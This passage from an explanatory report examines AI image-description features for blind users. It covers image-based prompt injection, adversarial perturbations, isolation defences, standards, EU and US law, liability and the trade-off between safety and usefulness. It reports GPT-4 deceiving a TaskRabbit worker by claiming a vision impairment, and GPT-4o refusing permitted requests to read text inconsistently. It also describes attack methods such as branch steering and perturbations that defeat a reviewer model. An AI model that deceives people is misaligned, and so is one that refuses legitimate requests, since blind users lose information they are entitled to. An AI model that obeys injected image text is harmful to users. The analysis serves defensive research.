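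*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agents, includes a version in which the quarantined model summarises everything it reads for the acting model. The quarantined model is told to describe any commands neutrally instead of repeating them, but an attacker who controls it can still influence the summary. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns of a similar weakness in systems that process images, where OCR software or a vision encoder may pass on text without a record that it came from an untrusted source.

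### The cost in completed tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss what each pattern makes harder but don't measure it. Three studies from 2026 measured it. *AgentSys* (2026) and Hu's team used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat. Hu's team also used SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs software after reading a bug report. Foerster's team used OSWorld, where an agent operates ordinary desktop programs.

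| Study | Test | No separation | Strict separation | Looser separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% (CaMeL) | 62.9% (Twin Agent) |
| *AgentSys* | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | Less than half as many (CaMeL and IsolateGPT) | 64.4% (AgentSys) |
| Hu and colleagues | SWE-bench with attacks added, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0% | 62.5% (Twin Agent) |
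| Foerster and colleagues | 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | 100%, by selection | 28% at the first attempt, 57% within five | Not tested |

On AgentDojo, strict separation blocked every attack but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's permitted retries from ten to three to save computing time, which they say lowered its score by about four percentage points. The zero on SWE-bench is an extreme case because that version allowed no communication between the two agents, so the one doing the repair never received the contents of the bug report.

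The looser designs seem to reduce performance very little on average, though the losses can be larger on particular tasks. Twin Agent completed 66.7 percent of the workplace-chat tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for the undefended agent, but made up the difference on other tasks. It also cost about twice as much to run on SWE-bench.

Looser separation also gives up the guarantee. The benchmarks' own attacks succeeded at most 0.8 percent of the time against Twin Agent (on AgentDojo and SWE-bench) and AgentSys (on AgentDojo). Hu's team then designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent, in which an injected instruction made the reading agent copy the attacker's text into a hint every time. The detector stopped most of these hints, but the acting agent eventually carried out the command in 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). None of the 11 succeeded again in five reruns each, which suggests that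 chance played a part, but an attacker with many targets can still expect some attempts to succeed.

The OSWorld result is the most relevant to pictures because the quarantined model looks at screenshots. Foerster and colleagues report that the design kept up to 57 percent of performance, but they counted a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. A user with one attempt would get 28 percent. The paper also reports that a small open model did better with separation, completing 29.0 percent of all tasks instead of 24.4, but the higher figure is based on three attempts per task. With only the first attempt counted, it completed about 22 percent. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while an alternative that consulted the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

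Foerster's team could still fool the quarantined model under strict separation. The planner's programs routinely included a step to close any cookie notice. When the team drew a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The team calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks among actions already in the plan. In another attack, a perturbed advertisement made the quarantined model return the wrong position with a plausible explanation. This got past the strongest check the team tried, which had an independent model review the answer.

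### Processing the picture on the user's own device

Running the model on the user's own device prevents a different harm. If a blind person photographs a bank statement, no company receives the picture, so none can keep it or lose it in a breach. AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, reports that Apple's new Image Explorer generates its descriptions on the device for this reason. NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, has a similar feature. The code change that first added it, *Support image descriptions using local AI model*, adds that online services can cost money and be slow, and that many users have poor connections or old computers.

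NV Access, the organisation that develops NVDA, released the feature for testing in October 2025, in an early "alpha" build of version 2026.1. *NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available* (Christensen, 2025) explains that users had to download about 230 MB of data, after which the software sent nothing to the internet. The feature was off by default. According to another NV Access post, *NVDA and accuracy on the web* (Quentin), it described a picture only when the user pressed a key. The feature therefore already followed several of the limits above.

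NVDA's image descriptions were often wrong without any attack. In replies to Christensen's post, one tester reported that it described a web page as a blue water bottle. Another gave it a screenshot of a Facebook post warning drivers that people were throwing rocks from a bridge. NVDA described it as "A man looking at his cellphone", while Be My AI, an online service, read out the warning. The developers responded by putting "Could be" before each description and telling users not to rely on the feature when the stakes were high. NVDA's note on the change, *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, acknowledges that this "doesn't address the underlying issue".

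NV Access then withdrew the feature. In January 2026, staff member Sean Budd confirmed that version 2026.1 wouldn't include it because the descriptions weren't good enough and the feature caused significant lag (çiçek, *Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha*, 2026). A few days after the finished version came out on May 5 (NV Access, *NVDA 2026.1 Released*, 2026), Christensen also cited the large download and slower start-up, and said that work on the feature was continuing (*In-Process is out*, 2026). NV Access' *NVDA Roadmap* still lists it as a long-term priority, intended for short private descriptions alongside add-ons that use larger online models. For now, NVDA users who want AI descriptions mostly depend on those add-ons, which generally send the picture to another company.

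The NVDA feature would also have been open to white-box attacks. Budd named the model in the discussion of the alpha build, and anyone can download that model. An attacker could calculate perturbations and test them on their own computer, where no provider can count or limit the attempts. A picture that fooled one copy would probably work against every user with the same version. Storing an on-device model in a protected format makes its parameters harder to extract, but they are still on machines that attackers can own.

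Local processing can still be a good choice despite these risks. A large model on a server is also open to white-box attack if its parameters are public, and a local model would keep the bank statement private even if it described it badly. But processing an image locally doesn't make the description more accurate. Microsoft warns that Narrator's descriptions, which can also be generated locally, may be inaccurate, including the data they give from charts.

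### A browser feature before and after

A hypothetical browser assistant describes every picture when a page loads. It sends the model the page's text, the user's name and her recent conversations. The model can open tabs and send messages, and the browser displays the model's replies as formatted text, with no limit on their length or number.

The redesigned feature works on one picture at a time, when the user presses a key. It sends the model that picture and a fixed prompt in a new session and gives the model no tools. The browser accepts up to 100 words of plain text in reply, marks the start and end of each description with a tone, and allows 300 descriptions a day. The table assumes that each crafted image fools the model.

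| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A perturbation makes a torn sofa sound like a bicycle | Succeeds | Still succeeds |
| A "brand new" label hides the tear | Succeeds | Still succeeds |
| The description omits a warning sign or contains abuse | Succeeds | Still succeeds |
| The description tells the shopper to confirm her bank details | Succeeds, with a link to a false website | Still succeeds as speech, but without an active link |
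| A remote image carries her name and late payment to the seller | Succeeds | Fails, because the model has no such data and the browser loads no image |
| The model asks her friends for money in her name | Succeeds | Fails, because the model can't send messages |
| A verbose image holds up the listener | Lasts for minutes | Lasts at most 40 seconds per request |
| A user submits a jailbreak image | Succeeds | Still succeeds, in replies of up to 100 words |
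| A user turns the feature into a free chatbot | Succeeds without limit | Still succeeds, up to 300 short replies a day |
| Attackers overload the service from many accounts | Succeeds | Needs more accounts |

Chrome's default route already has some of these limits, but it sends pictures when the page loads.

If the shopper also wants an agent that can write to sellers, the developer should keep that agent separate from the description model and build its confirmation questions from the actual commands. The agent shouldn't treat the description as trusted text. A browser might store descriptions in the accessibility tree, the version of a page that screen readers use, and some agents read that tree to navigate. An instruction that the description model had copied from a photograph would then reach a model with tools. *ORBIT*'s dual-LLM defence treats the accessibility tree as untrusted.

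The false descriptions in the first rows are still possible because they don't depend on anything the redesign removed. Whether the sofa is torn or new is one bit of information. Any description useful to the shopper must contain at least that much, so limiting its length cannot prevent a false one.

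## What do provider rules, standards and laws require?

Even the redesigned browser feature can give a false description, and none of the provider rules, standards or laws below sets a maximum attack success rate for an ordinary image-description feature. Providers publish rules for their own models and can change them at any time. Standards bodies recommend controls that developers may ignore. Regulators and courts can enforce laws, but the laws that deal most directly with images on web pages address whether a description exists, not whether an attacker could falsify it.

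### What providers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a model's instructions by source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Images count as untrusted data, so the model should treat a sentence in a picture as information unless someone with authority tells it to do otherwise. For example, a user who asks for help with a photographed worksheet authorizes the model to answer its questions, but a shopper who asks for a description of a sofa doesn't authorize it to follow the seller's hidden text. OpenAI revises these rules often, and UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, already links to a December 2025 edition.

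Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs, although its example is an email rather than a picture. Google has mostly described defences rather than a ranking. In June 2025, its security team listed several for Gemini, including software that looks for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, and requests for confirmation before some actions.

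Outsiders can learn from these documents what the companies are aiming for, which makes failures easier to identify, but the documents don't guarantee the behaviour. Through persistent rewording, Chen and colleagues got GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to carry out instructions from pictures in almost half of cases, although both companies' rules prohibit this. The rules also apply only to instructions, so a model that accepts a false label or misperceives a perturbed picture hasn't broken them.

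Microsoft tells people not to use its rich image descriptions for medical images that a user might take as medical advice, images in legal or financial documents where accuracy is critical, cultural or religious symbols without proper context, or any image containing a map, a flag or a globe.

A blind user can't easily follow this list. Someone who presses the key on an unlabelled picture often wants to know what kind of picture it is, and learns that it is a map only from the description Microsoft advises against. The company's FAQ doesn't mention any check that would detect such pictures and refuse to describe them. The list therefore works mainly as a warning to distrust certain descriptions after hearing them, and a crafted image can defeat even that by causing the model to describe a financial document as something else.

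Microsoft's feature may describe how people in a picture appear to feel, but Microsoft says nobody should use it to infer the emotions of employees or students. This restriction probably comes from the EU AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, and Microsoft says its feature uses none. The feature may still identify a famous athlete from the name and number on a jersey, for example, but it doesn't compare faces.

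### What OWASP recommends

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its best-known document on language models ranks ten risks. The latest edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), again puts prompt injection first. Respan, a company that sells security testing, reports in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, that the entry now explicitly covers instructions hidden in images and audio files. The previous edition's entry, reproduced in *OWASP LLM01*, had already raised the possibility and called for more research into defences specific to such inputs.

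Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new edition's central advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. The entry on excessive agency calls for minimal permissions and a fixed policy check before any privileged action. The entry on unbounded consumption calls for limits on input size, request rate and spending. The entry on output handling now covers apps that automatically load resources named in a model's reply, which is how Rehberger's demonstration sent out a private conversation.

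An auditor can test most of these controls by checking whether the description model can use a "send message" tool, or whether the app loads a remote picture. But the advice fits agents better than screen readers, because a listener relies on the description itself, which is wrong whenever the model is fooled. OWASP lists false output separately, as "misinformation", in seventh place.

OWASP's ranking is weak evidence of how often the listed risks occur. For the first time, OWASP combined its members' votes with a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the result. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. The project's leaders attribute this to successful defence, but the count would also be low if few people tried such attacks or few victims noticed them. Misinformation ranked near the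 top on incidents but near the bottom in the vote.

OWASP also publishes a more detailed document, the AI Security Verification Standard, which it describes as a catalogue of testable requirements in three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 is for products that face customers or handle personal data, and Level 3 is for critical uses. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an independent review, highlights requirement 2.7.2 as part of Level 1. Under it, developers must treat text extracted from an image as untrusted and screen it as they would typed text. At Level 2, the same chapter of the standard also calls for software that checks images for perturbations or known attack patterns, and blocks the image or restricts the model when it finds one.

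The requirement about text is fairly easy to test, and Eric (2026) gives a small example of how to do it properly in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal injection"). He gave Gemma 4, an open model from Google, a poster for an invented event and a note containing a fake secret. He tested four versions five times each: a poster with a clear instruction, a poster with the same instruction in low contrast, a clean poster, and a clean poster with the instruction in the accompanying text.

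The model reported a public code from the poster in all 20 runs, so the picture had reached it. It never obeyed the instruction or revealed the secret. The typed instruction failed too, so the result doesn't show that pictures are a safe channel. Ten attempts with pictures are also too few to prove much. If the attempts were independent, a model that obeyed such instructions 26 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of not obeying any of the ten.

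An auditor can only partly test the requirement about perturbations. They can confirm that a detector exists and that flagged pictures are blocked. But the requirement doesn't specify a perturbation budget, which attacks the detector must catch or an acceptable miss rate, so a detector that misses most of Jia and colleagues' pictures could pass.

Another guide, OWASP's *2. Input threats*, recommends controls that include monitoring, rate limits, restricted access and special handling of unusual inputs. OWASP makes an exception for attackers who can use the same or a similar model, as in a transfer attack. It also suggests hiding the model's confidence scores, because attackers can use them to refine an adversarial image. Hiding them could conflict with the needs of listeners, who have few other clues to how sure the model is.

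### What NIST offers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a common vocabulary for attacks rather than rules that a product can pass or fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and lists possible defences for each class, with their limits. It classes a perturbation that makes a model caption an image falsely as an "evasion" attack, and an instruction that a third party has placed in a photograph as "indirect prompt injection". NIST wants the taxonomy to inform later standards, and Vassilev has said that its index can help companies that build compliance checks.

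Against evasion, the report discusses adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing has the attraction that its protection is a mathematical guarantee. The software classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p* under noise of standard deviation *σ*, no perturbation shorter than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

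can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and an answer that wins 99 percent of the time, *R* is about 0.58. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a small picture by 16/255 has a length of about 24. The guarantee also applies to a choice from a fixed set of answers, while a description can take countless forms. So the control that is easiest to verify gives no assurance against the attacks that work on closed models.

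### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to resist adversarial images. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no numerical threshold for an appropriate level and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Providers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

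The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is based outside the EU. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, grading students or assessing claims for public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

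An ordinary image-description feature belongs to neither group. Describing a photograph of a sofa, for example, isn't a listed use. The same model could fall under Article 15 if a company built it into software that ranks applicants by their portfolios. The requirements depend on what the system is for, so a blind person's greater reliance on it doesn't by itself make them stricter.

A screen-reader feature would normally not be high-risk under the AI Act even if it counted as a medical device. It arguably could count as one, because the EU's definition includes products intended to compensate for a disability. But software that doesn't inform diagnosis or treatment, or monitor the body, normally belongs to the lowest class of device, which its maker can certify without an independent assessment. An app that offered to interpret photographs of moles could be high-risk, because it would inform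 diagnosis.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it adversarially and protect it against theft and tampering. The testing is meant to find large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, so the requirement doesn't set a standard for how models describe images.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may eventually matter more. It covers most commercial software, including browsers, regardless of the AI's risk category, and its main duties are due to start in December 2027. Manufacturers must provide security appropriate to the risks and deal with vulnerabilities. If a hidden instruction can make a browser leak private data, the browser seems to have a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It is an open question whether a model has one if a perturbed image can make it describe a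 sofa as a bicycle.

### Laws that require text alternatives

Accessibility laws, by contrast, encourage more image descriptions. Most rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. WCAG requires each image to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose, with exceptions for decoration and a few other cases. This requirement is part of Level A, the most basic level, so laws that require Level AA include it.

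The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to online shops, banks, e-book sellers and several other kinds of business, with an exemption for very small service companies. It requires websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, and businesses usually show this by following a European standard that incorporates WCAG 2.1 Level AA. In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, and a 2024 rule made WCAG 2.1 Level AA the standard for their websites and apps, including those contractors provide for them. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both of the rule's deadlines by a year, four days before the first would have taken effect.

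| Rule | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses in the sectors it covers | June 28, 2025 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Governments of areas with at least 50,000 people | April 26, 2027 |
| ADA Title II web rule | Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of AI for the listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 |
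| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The US dates could move again. The department plans to consider changing the substance of the rule. It expects to enforce the rule on the new dates only if it proposes no such changes and no reason for further delay arises. In the meantime, governments still have a general duty under the ADA to make their services accessible. The department acknowledges that some disabled people will have to request accessible documents and wait for them.

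One reason for the delay was that the department concluded generative AI does not yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale, so governments still need staff to do much of the work. It cited letters from universities and schools about their limited resources, and one from a congressman who wrote that AI can't reliably convert scientific and mathematical material without human oversight. Accessibility organisations disagreed with the delay, arguing that developers can make even complex learning technology accessible when they plan for it from the start, and that many colleges had already made progress.

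WCAG doesn't specify who or what must write alt text, so a machine-written description can meet the requirement if it serves the same purpose as the image. Machine-written descriptions often don't, because an image's purpose depends on the page. For example, a model may correctly describe an icon as a magnifying glass when the user needs to hear "Search". A false description also fails the requirement, even if it is fluent.

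Chrome's image descriptions can't satisfy WCAG on a site's behalf, because WCAG requires text that the page itself associates with the image, and Chrome generates its descriptions in the visitor's browser.

A site owner who uses software to fill in missing alt text takes on a further risk from crafted images. If a seller's photograph causes the software to write a false description at upload, that description becomes part of the page and every screen-reader user hears it. It may also lose the "Appears to be" that tells listeners a machine wrote it. However, the site can have a person check the text before publication, which isn't possible when the description is generated in the visitor's browser.

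The European Accessibility Act doesn't cover third-party content that the business neither funds, develops nor controls, and the US rule generally exempts what members of the public post on a government's site. A marketplace might therefore have no duty to supply alt text for a private seller's photograph, though its claim to the exception would be weaker if it edits sellers' pictures. The pictures that a stranger can most easily craft are thus among the most likely to lack alt text, and blind visitors will use an image-description feature to find out what they show.

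### Who answers for a false description?

The seller who crafted the photograph is responsible for the deception, but the shopper may never find him. Whether she can hold anyone else responsible depends on who produced the false words and what harm they caused. No court appears to have issued a reported judgment about an image-description feature, so the answers below are based on general rules.

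The site owner's legal position is weakest when the false words are in its own alt text. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to machine-written alt text. If the page has no alt text and the shopper's own software describes the picture, the site has made no false statement, but it may have broken an accessibility law by leaving the text out. Under Title II, a person can sue a public body for an order to fix the page and for legal fees.

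The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change the liability of the company that provides the feature. It covers software, including free software supplied commercially, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts must consider the needs of the people the product is for, which favours blind claimants. An attacker's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the company's liability.

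The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A person who took the wrong dose of a medicine because the software missed a decimal point might have a claim, while a shopper who paid a fraudster for a torn sofa would have to rely on other law.

Even against the patient, the company could argue that a wrong dose is merely wrong information, and the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The patient would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. The patient's argument seems stronger because the company designed the software and sells or supplies it, but no court has tested that argument for picture descriptions.

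A list of unsuitable uses wouldn't settle the case either, because under the directive a company can't exclude its liability by contract. A court would consider the list when judging what safety people could expect, but it would also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, and it is easy to foresee a blind person pointing a description feature at a medicine packet. Microsoft also tells users of Click to Do, another way to reach its image descriptions, that whichever app provides an action is responsible for the results. This helps users work out where to complain, but it can't determine who is legally liable.

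The model's developer is often a different company, which can be liable under the directive alongside the feature's provider if its model is a defective component and caused the damage. A developer who releases an open model outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a commercial feature on that model is not. An app maker who uses such a model may therefore be the only party an injured user can sue.

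## How much usefulness does protection cost?

A company that could be liable for a false description has a reason to make its software refuse to describe doubtful pictures. A refusal protects the company but leaves a blind user without a description, often when nobody has tampered with the picture. To compare safeguards, we need to count the useful answers they block as well as the attacks they stop.

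### Scoring protection and usefulness together

Nguyen and colleagues, who developed the AVERT defence, combine two percentages. *P* is the share of attacks that a defence stops. *U* is the share of its usual performance on clean pictures that the model keeps, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The defence-utility score is their harmonic mean:

*F* = 2*PU* / (*P* + *U*)

Software that refuses every request stops every attack, but its *U* is zero, so it scores zero. Software also scores zero if it lets every attack through, because its *P* is zero, even if its descriptions are perfect. An ordinary average would give each of them 50. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower of the two numbers, so a perfect result on one can't make up for a terrible result on the other.

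The table shows results for Qwen2-VL, except for the first row, which follows from the formula.

| Defence | Attacks stopped (*P*) | Usefulness kept (*U*) | Score (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| CARE | 100% | 7.4% | 13.8 |
| None | 13.9% | 100% | 24.5 |
| ECSO | 24.4% | 99.9% | 39.3 |
| DiffPure | 100% | 68.5% | 81.3 |
| AVERT | 99.4% | 98.0% | 98.7 |

CARE removes a fixed set of directions from the model's internal vectors for every picture. This stops all the attacks but damages the model so badly that CARE scores lower than no defence. ECSO has the model check whether its own answer is harmful and rewrites the answer only if the check flags it. Most injected answers, such as an advertisement or a link, don't look harmful, so ECSO usually leaves them unchanged.

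AVERT kept 98.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's usefulness on average, but the model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, fell from 86.1 to 76.8. Blind users who mostly want the model to read letters and labels aloud would lose far more than 2 percent of its usefulness.

The score also depends on what the attacker knows. Attackers who knew about AVERT and the user's question succeeded 22.9 percent of the time, which lowers AVERT's score on Qwen2-VL from 98.7 to about 86.

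### False alarms when attacks are rare

The formula gives *P* and *U* equal weight, however rare attacks are. How often crafted images reach description features is unknown, so assume that one picture in 10,000 contains an attack that would succeed. On the development data, AVERT flagged 99.5 percent of successful injections and 5.2 percent of clean answers. In a million pictures, that would produce

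correct flags = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.995 ≈ 100

wrong flags = 1,000,000 × 0.9999 × 0.052 ≈ 52,000

Only about one in 520 of AVERT's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, AVERT could flag only about one clean answer in 10,000.

A TalkBack user who had the daily average of 90 unlabelled images described would get four or five false alarms a day and encounter an attack about once every 111 days. The real false-alarm rate would probably be higher, because AVERT flags long answers more often and image descriptions tend to be longer than answers to short questions.

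A developer can make the test less sensitive. When Nguyen and colleagues set AVERT's thresholds to flag at most 0.25 percent of clean development answers, it stopped 78.6 percent of one family of attacks on Qwen2-VL. When the thresholds flagged more than 5 percent, it stopped 99.8 percent. In the example of a million pictures, the less sensitive setting would avoid almost 50,000 false alarms but let through about 21 of the 100 attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a person whose picture sets off the alarm.

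### Try again or refuse?

If a flag triggers a refusal, 52,000 harmless requests in the example get no description. The users can't easily get around this, because the same picture will probably be flagged again if they resend it.

When AVERT flags an answer, it triggers a second attempt instead of a refusal. It leaves unflagged answers alone, so the whole 2 percent loss on Qwen2-VL comes from second attempts. If AVERT flagged 5.2 percent of the benchmark answers, the second attempts kept roughly 60 percent of the original answers' usefulness on average, while refusals would have kept none. A second attempt also gives the user something to ask about or check, such as a label the model has only partly read.

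The loss in usefulness varies by task. AVERT left Qwen2-VL's scores unchanged on MMBench and MME, two tests with short answers, but lowered its score on open-ended questions from 62.4 to 59.5. Image descriptions are more like the open-ended answers, so they may also get worse.

The test also makes everyone wait longer. On the team's hardware, the average answer took 4.25 seconds with AVERT and 2.00 without it. Over a million pictures, that adds up to 625 hours of extra waiting to stop about 100 attacks.

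For the 100 pictures that really are attacks, a refusal would be safer than a second attempt, which can still contain invented details. An app could warn the listener whenever it gives a second attempt, but people will soon learn to ignore a warning that is right once in 520 times. For ordinary descriptions, trying again without comment seems the better choice. Stopping to ask the user makes more sense when an agent is about to send money, since a false alarm then adds one confirmation step, while a missed attack could lose the user their savings.

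### Describing and identifying people

Some requests are hard to judge even when nobody has altered the picture. A blind wedding guest may want to know who is standing by the door and what they look like, and a stalker may want the same information about a stranger.

This question came up as soon as vision-language models reached blind users. In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes began developing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photographs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), testing started with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users. By September there were 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

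The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of family members, some of whom had died. OpenAI decided to let the Be My Eyes product describe people's faces but not name them, and said it hoped to find a way to allow identification one day.

For users in general, GPT-4V was stricter. OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions that the picture didn't support, such as who looked dangerous. In internal tests, it refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone, a figure that corresponds to *P*. The system card doesn't report how often the model mistakenly refused harmless questions about people, so nobody can calculate *F* from it.

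The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that GPT-4 couldn't recognise people with few photographs online and was far less capable than dedicated face-search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes. The site also pointed out that the model may get a stranger's gender or emotional state wrong even when it names nobody.

OpenAI left open whether blind people should get special consideration in these decisions. Microsoft now sets a similar limit for Narrator, which may describe how people appear to feel but doesn't compare faces.

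In the diary study of everyday use by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 59 of 549 questions that the photographs could answer, even though the app added no restrictions of its own. Of the declined questions, 28 were requests to read text, which the model refused mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, and 15 were requests to identify people or objects.

The refusals were inconsistent. The model refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but described the appearance of two others when they asked about themselves. It transcribed in full a letter containing one man's salary payments but refused to read similar details from another man's post. A third man got a description of someone by accidentally misspelling his request.

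The model's caution was also misplaced. When text was too unclear to read, it tended to answer confidently instead of declining. Overall, it gave false answers about twice as often as it declined.

Participants generally wanted more information. One asked for "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" about emotion, gender and eye colour. Another preferred more information to less, but objected when the app called a scene "warm", because she didn't want software to tell her how to feel. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that refusals can cut people off from information they can't get privately any other way. For example, someone whose app won't read a letter about her debts has to show it to a sighted person. The researchers recommend alerting users to sensitive content without blocking access to it.

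These views deserve weight because sighted people get much of this information at a glance. But neither the diary study nor the Be My Eyes trial reports the views of the people in the photographs, who would bear much of the risk if software named them.

### Reading CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Blind visitors can't see the letters, and the site can't put them in the alt text because programs could read them there. WCAG therefore requires a version that uses another sense, usually hearing, but not every site provides one, and audio doesn't help someone who is both deaf and blind. An image-description feature could help blind visitors pass the test by telling them the letters, but it could also help programs that create fake accounts.

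OpenAI tested GPT-4V's ability to solve CAPTCHAs and warned that a powerful, easily available CAPTCHA breaker could defeat security measures and let AI systems into services meant for people. The system card doesn't include the results. The Decoder reported that the model was said to be good enough to get past common CAPTCHAs.

A provider could make an exception for users who say they are blind, but anyone can say so. 80 Level's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Won't Shy Away From Deceiving Humans* recounts a pre-release test in which GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Requiring proof would prevent such false claims, but blind people would then have to disclose a disability to use an ordinary website.

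The number of requests is a better clue to a user's purpose than what the user claims. An individual may need to pass a few CAPTCHAs a day, whereas someone creating accounts in bulk may need to pass thousands. The redesigned browser feature's limit of 300 descriptions a day would rarely affect the individual but would seriously slow down the bulk account creator. Neither the limit nor a refusal would stop an abuser who runs an open model on their own computer.

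### Perturbations that protect a picture's owner

The owner of a picture can also perturb it to stop models from extracting private details. Earlier methods tended to spoil the model's answers to all questions. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAda, a method meant to block only answers to private questions.

ProAda computes changes of up to 16 brightness steps per pixel value and alternates between two aims. For a private question, such as a person's age, it moves the model's answer towards "Unknown". For a permitted question, such as whether the picture contains a building, it keeps the answer close to the original:

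minimise *L*(answer to a private question, "Unknown")

minimise *L*(answer to a permitted question, original answer)

It takes about nine steps towards the first aim for every step towards the second. During this process, it shifts the numerical form of the private questions so that the perturbation will also work on new wordings. A small classifier rejects any shift that makes a question stop looking private.

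The team tested ProAda on 200 photographs with full access to BLIP-2. The model answered "Unknown" to 93.0 percent of private questions and gave nearly the same answer as before to 92.4 percent of permitted ones. The team had computed the protection from a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the permitted ones, so most test questions were new. One version of an earlier method, CroPA, blocked 93.8 percent of private questions but preserved only 43.1 percent of permitted answers. In the defence-utility formula, ProAda would score 92.7 and this version of CroPA 59.1.

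These scores depend on who decides which questions are private. The private list includes the name and dosage of a medicine, the total on a receipt, the date and time on a ticket, a person's facial expression and the location of a landmark. Blind people ask description apps about many of these things. The permitted list includes whether a picture contains text, so a blind person could learn that there is text but not what the text is. Every blocked question about a ticket counts as a success for ProAda, even when a blind person asked it to find out when a concert starts.

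A sighted visitor can still read the ticket, because the perturbation affects only models. Blurring the details would hide them from everyone, whereas the perturbation hides them from companies that collect data automatically and from people who rely on a model to read images for them.

The reader also can't tell that the owner chose the answer, because "Unknown" sounds like an ordinary failure of the app. Bai and colleagues tried other target answers as well. The highest-scoring one was "0", which blocked 99.0 percent of private questions and preserved 98.7 percent of permitted answers. With that target, a blind reader who asked for the total on a receipt would hear a false price.

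ProAda is much less reliable on a model whose parameters the owner doesn't have. When the team tested the pictures made for BLIP-2 on InstructBLIP, a related model, the answers to private questions changed in 53.8 percent of cases but became "Unknown" in only 9.6 percent. The other changed answers were different replies, possibly false ones. On LLaVA 1.5, only 10.4 percent of the answers changed. The owner therefore gets little protection from most models, and the reader may get wrong answers. Neither list of questions includes a plain request to describe the picture, so the tests don't show what someone who pressed a "describe" button would hear.

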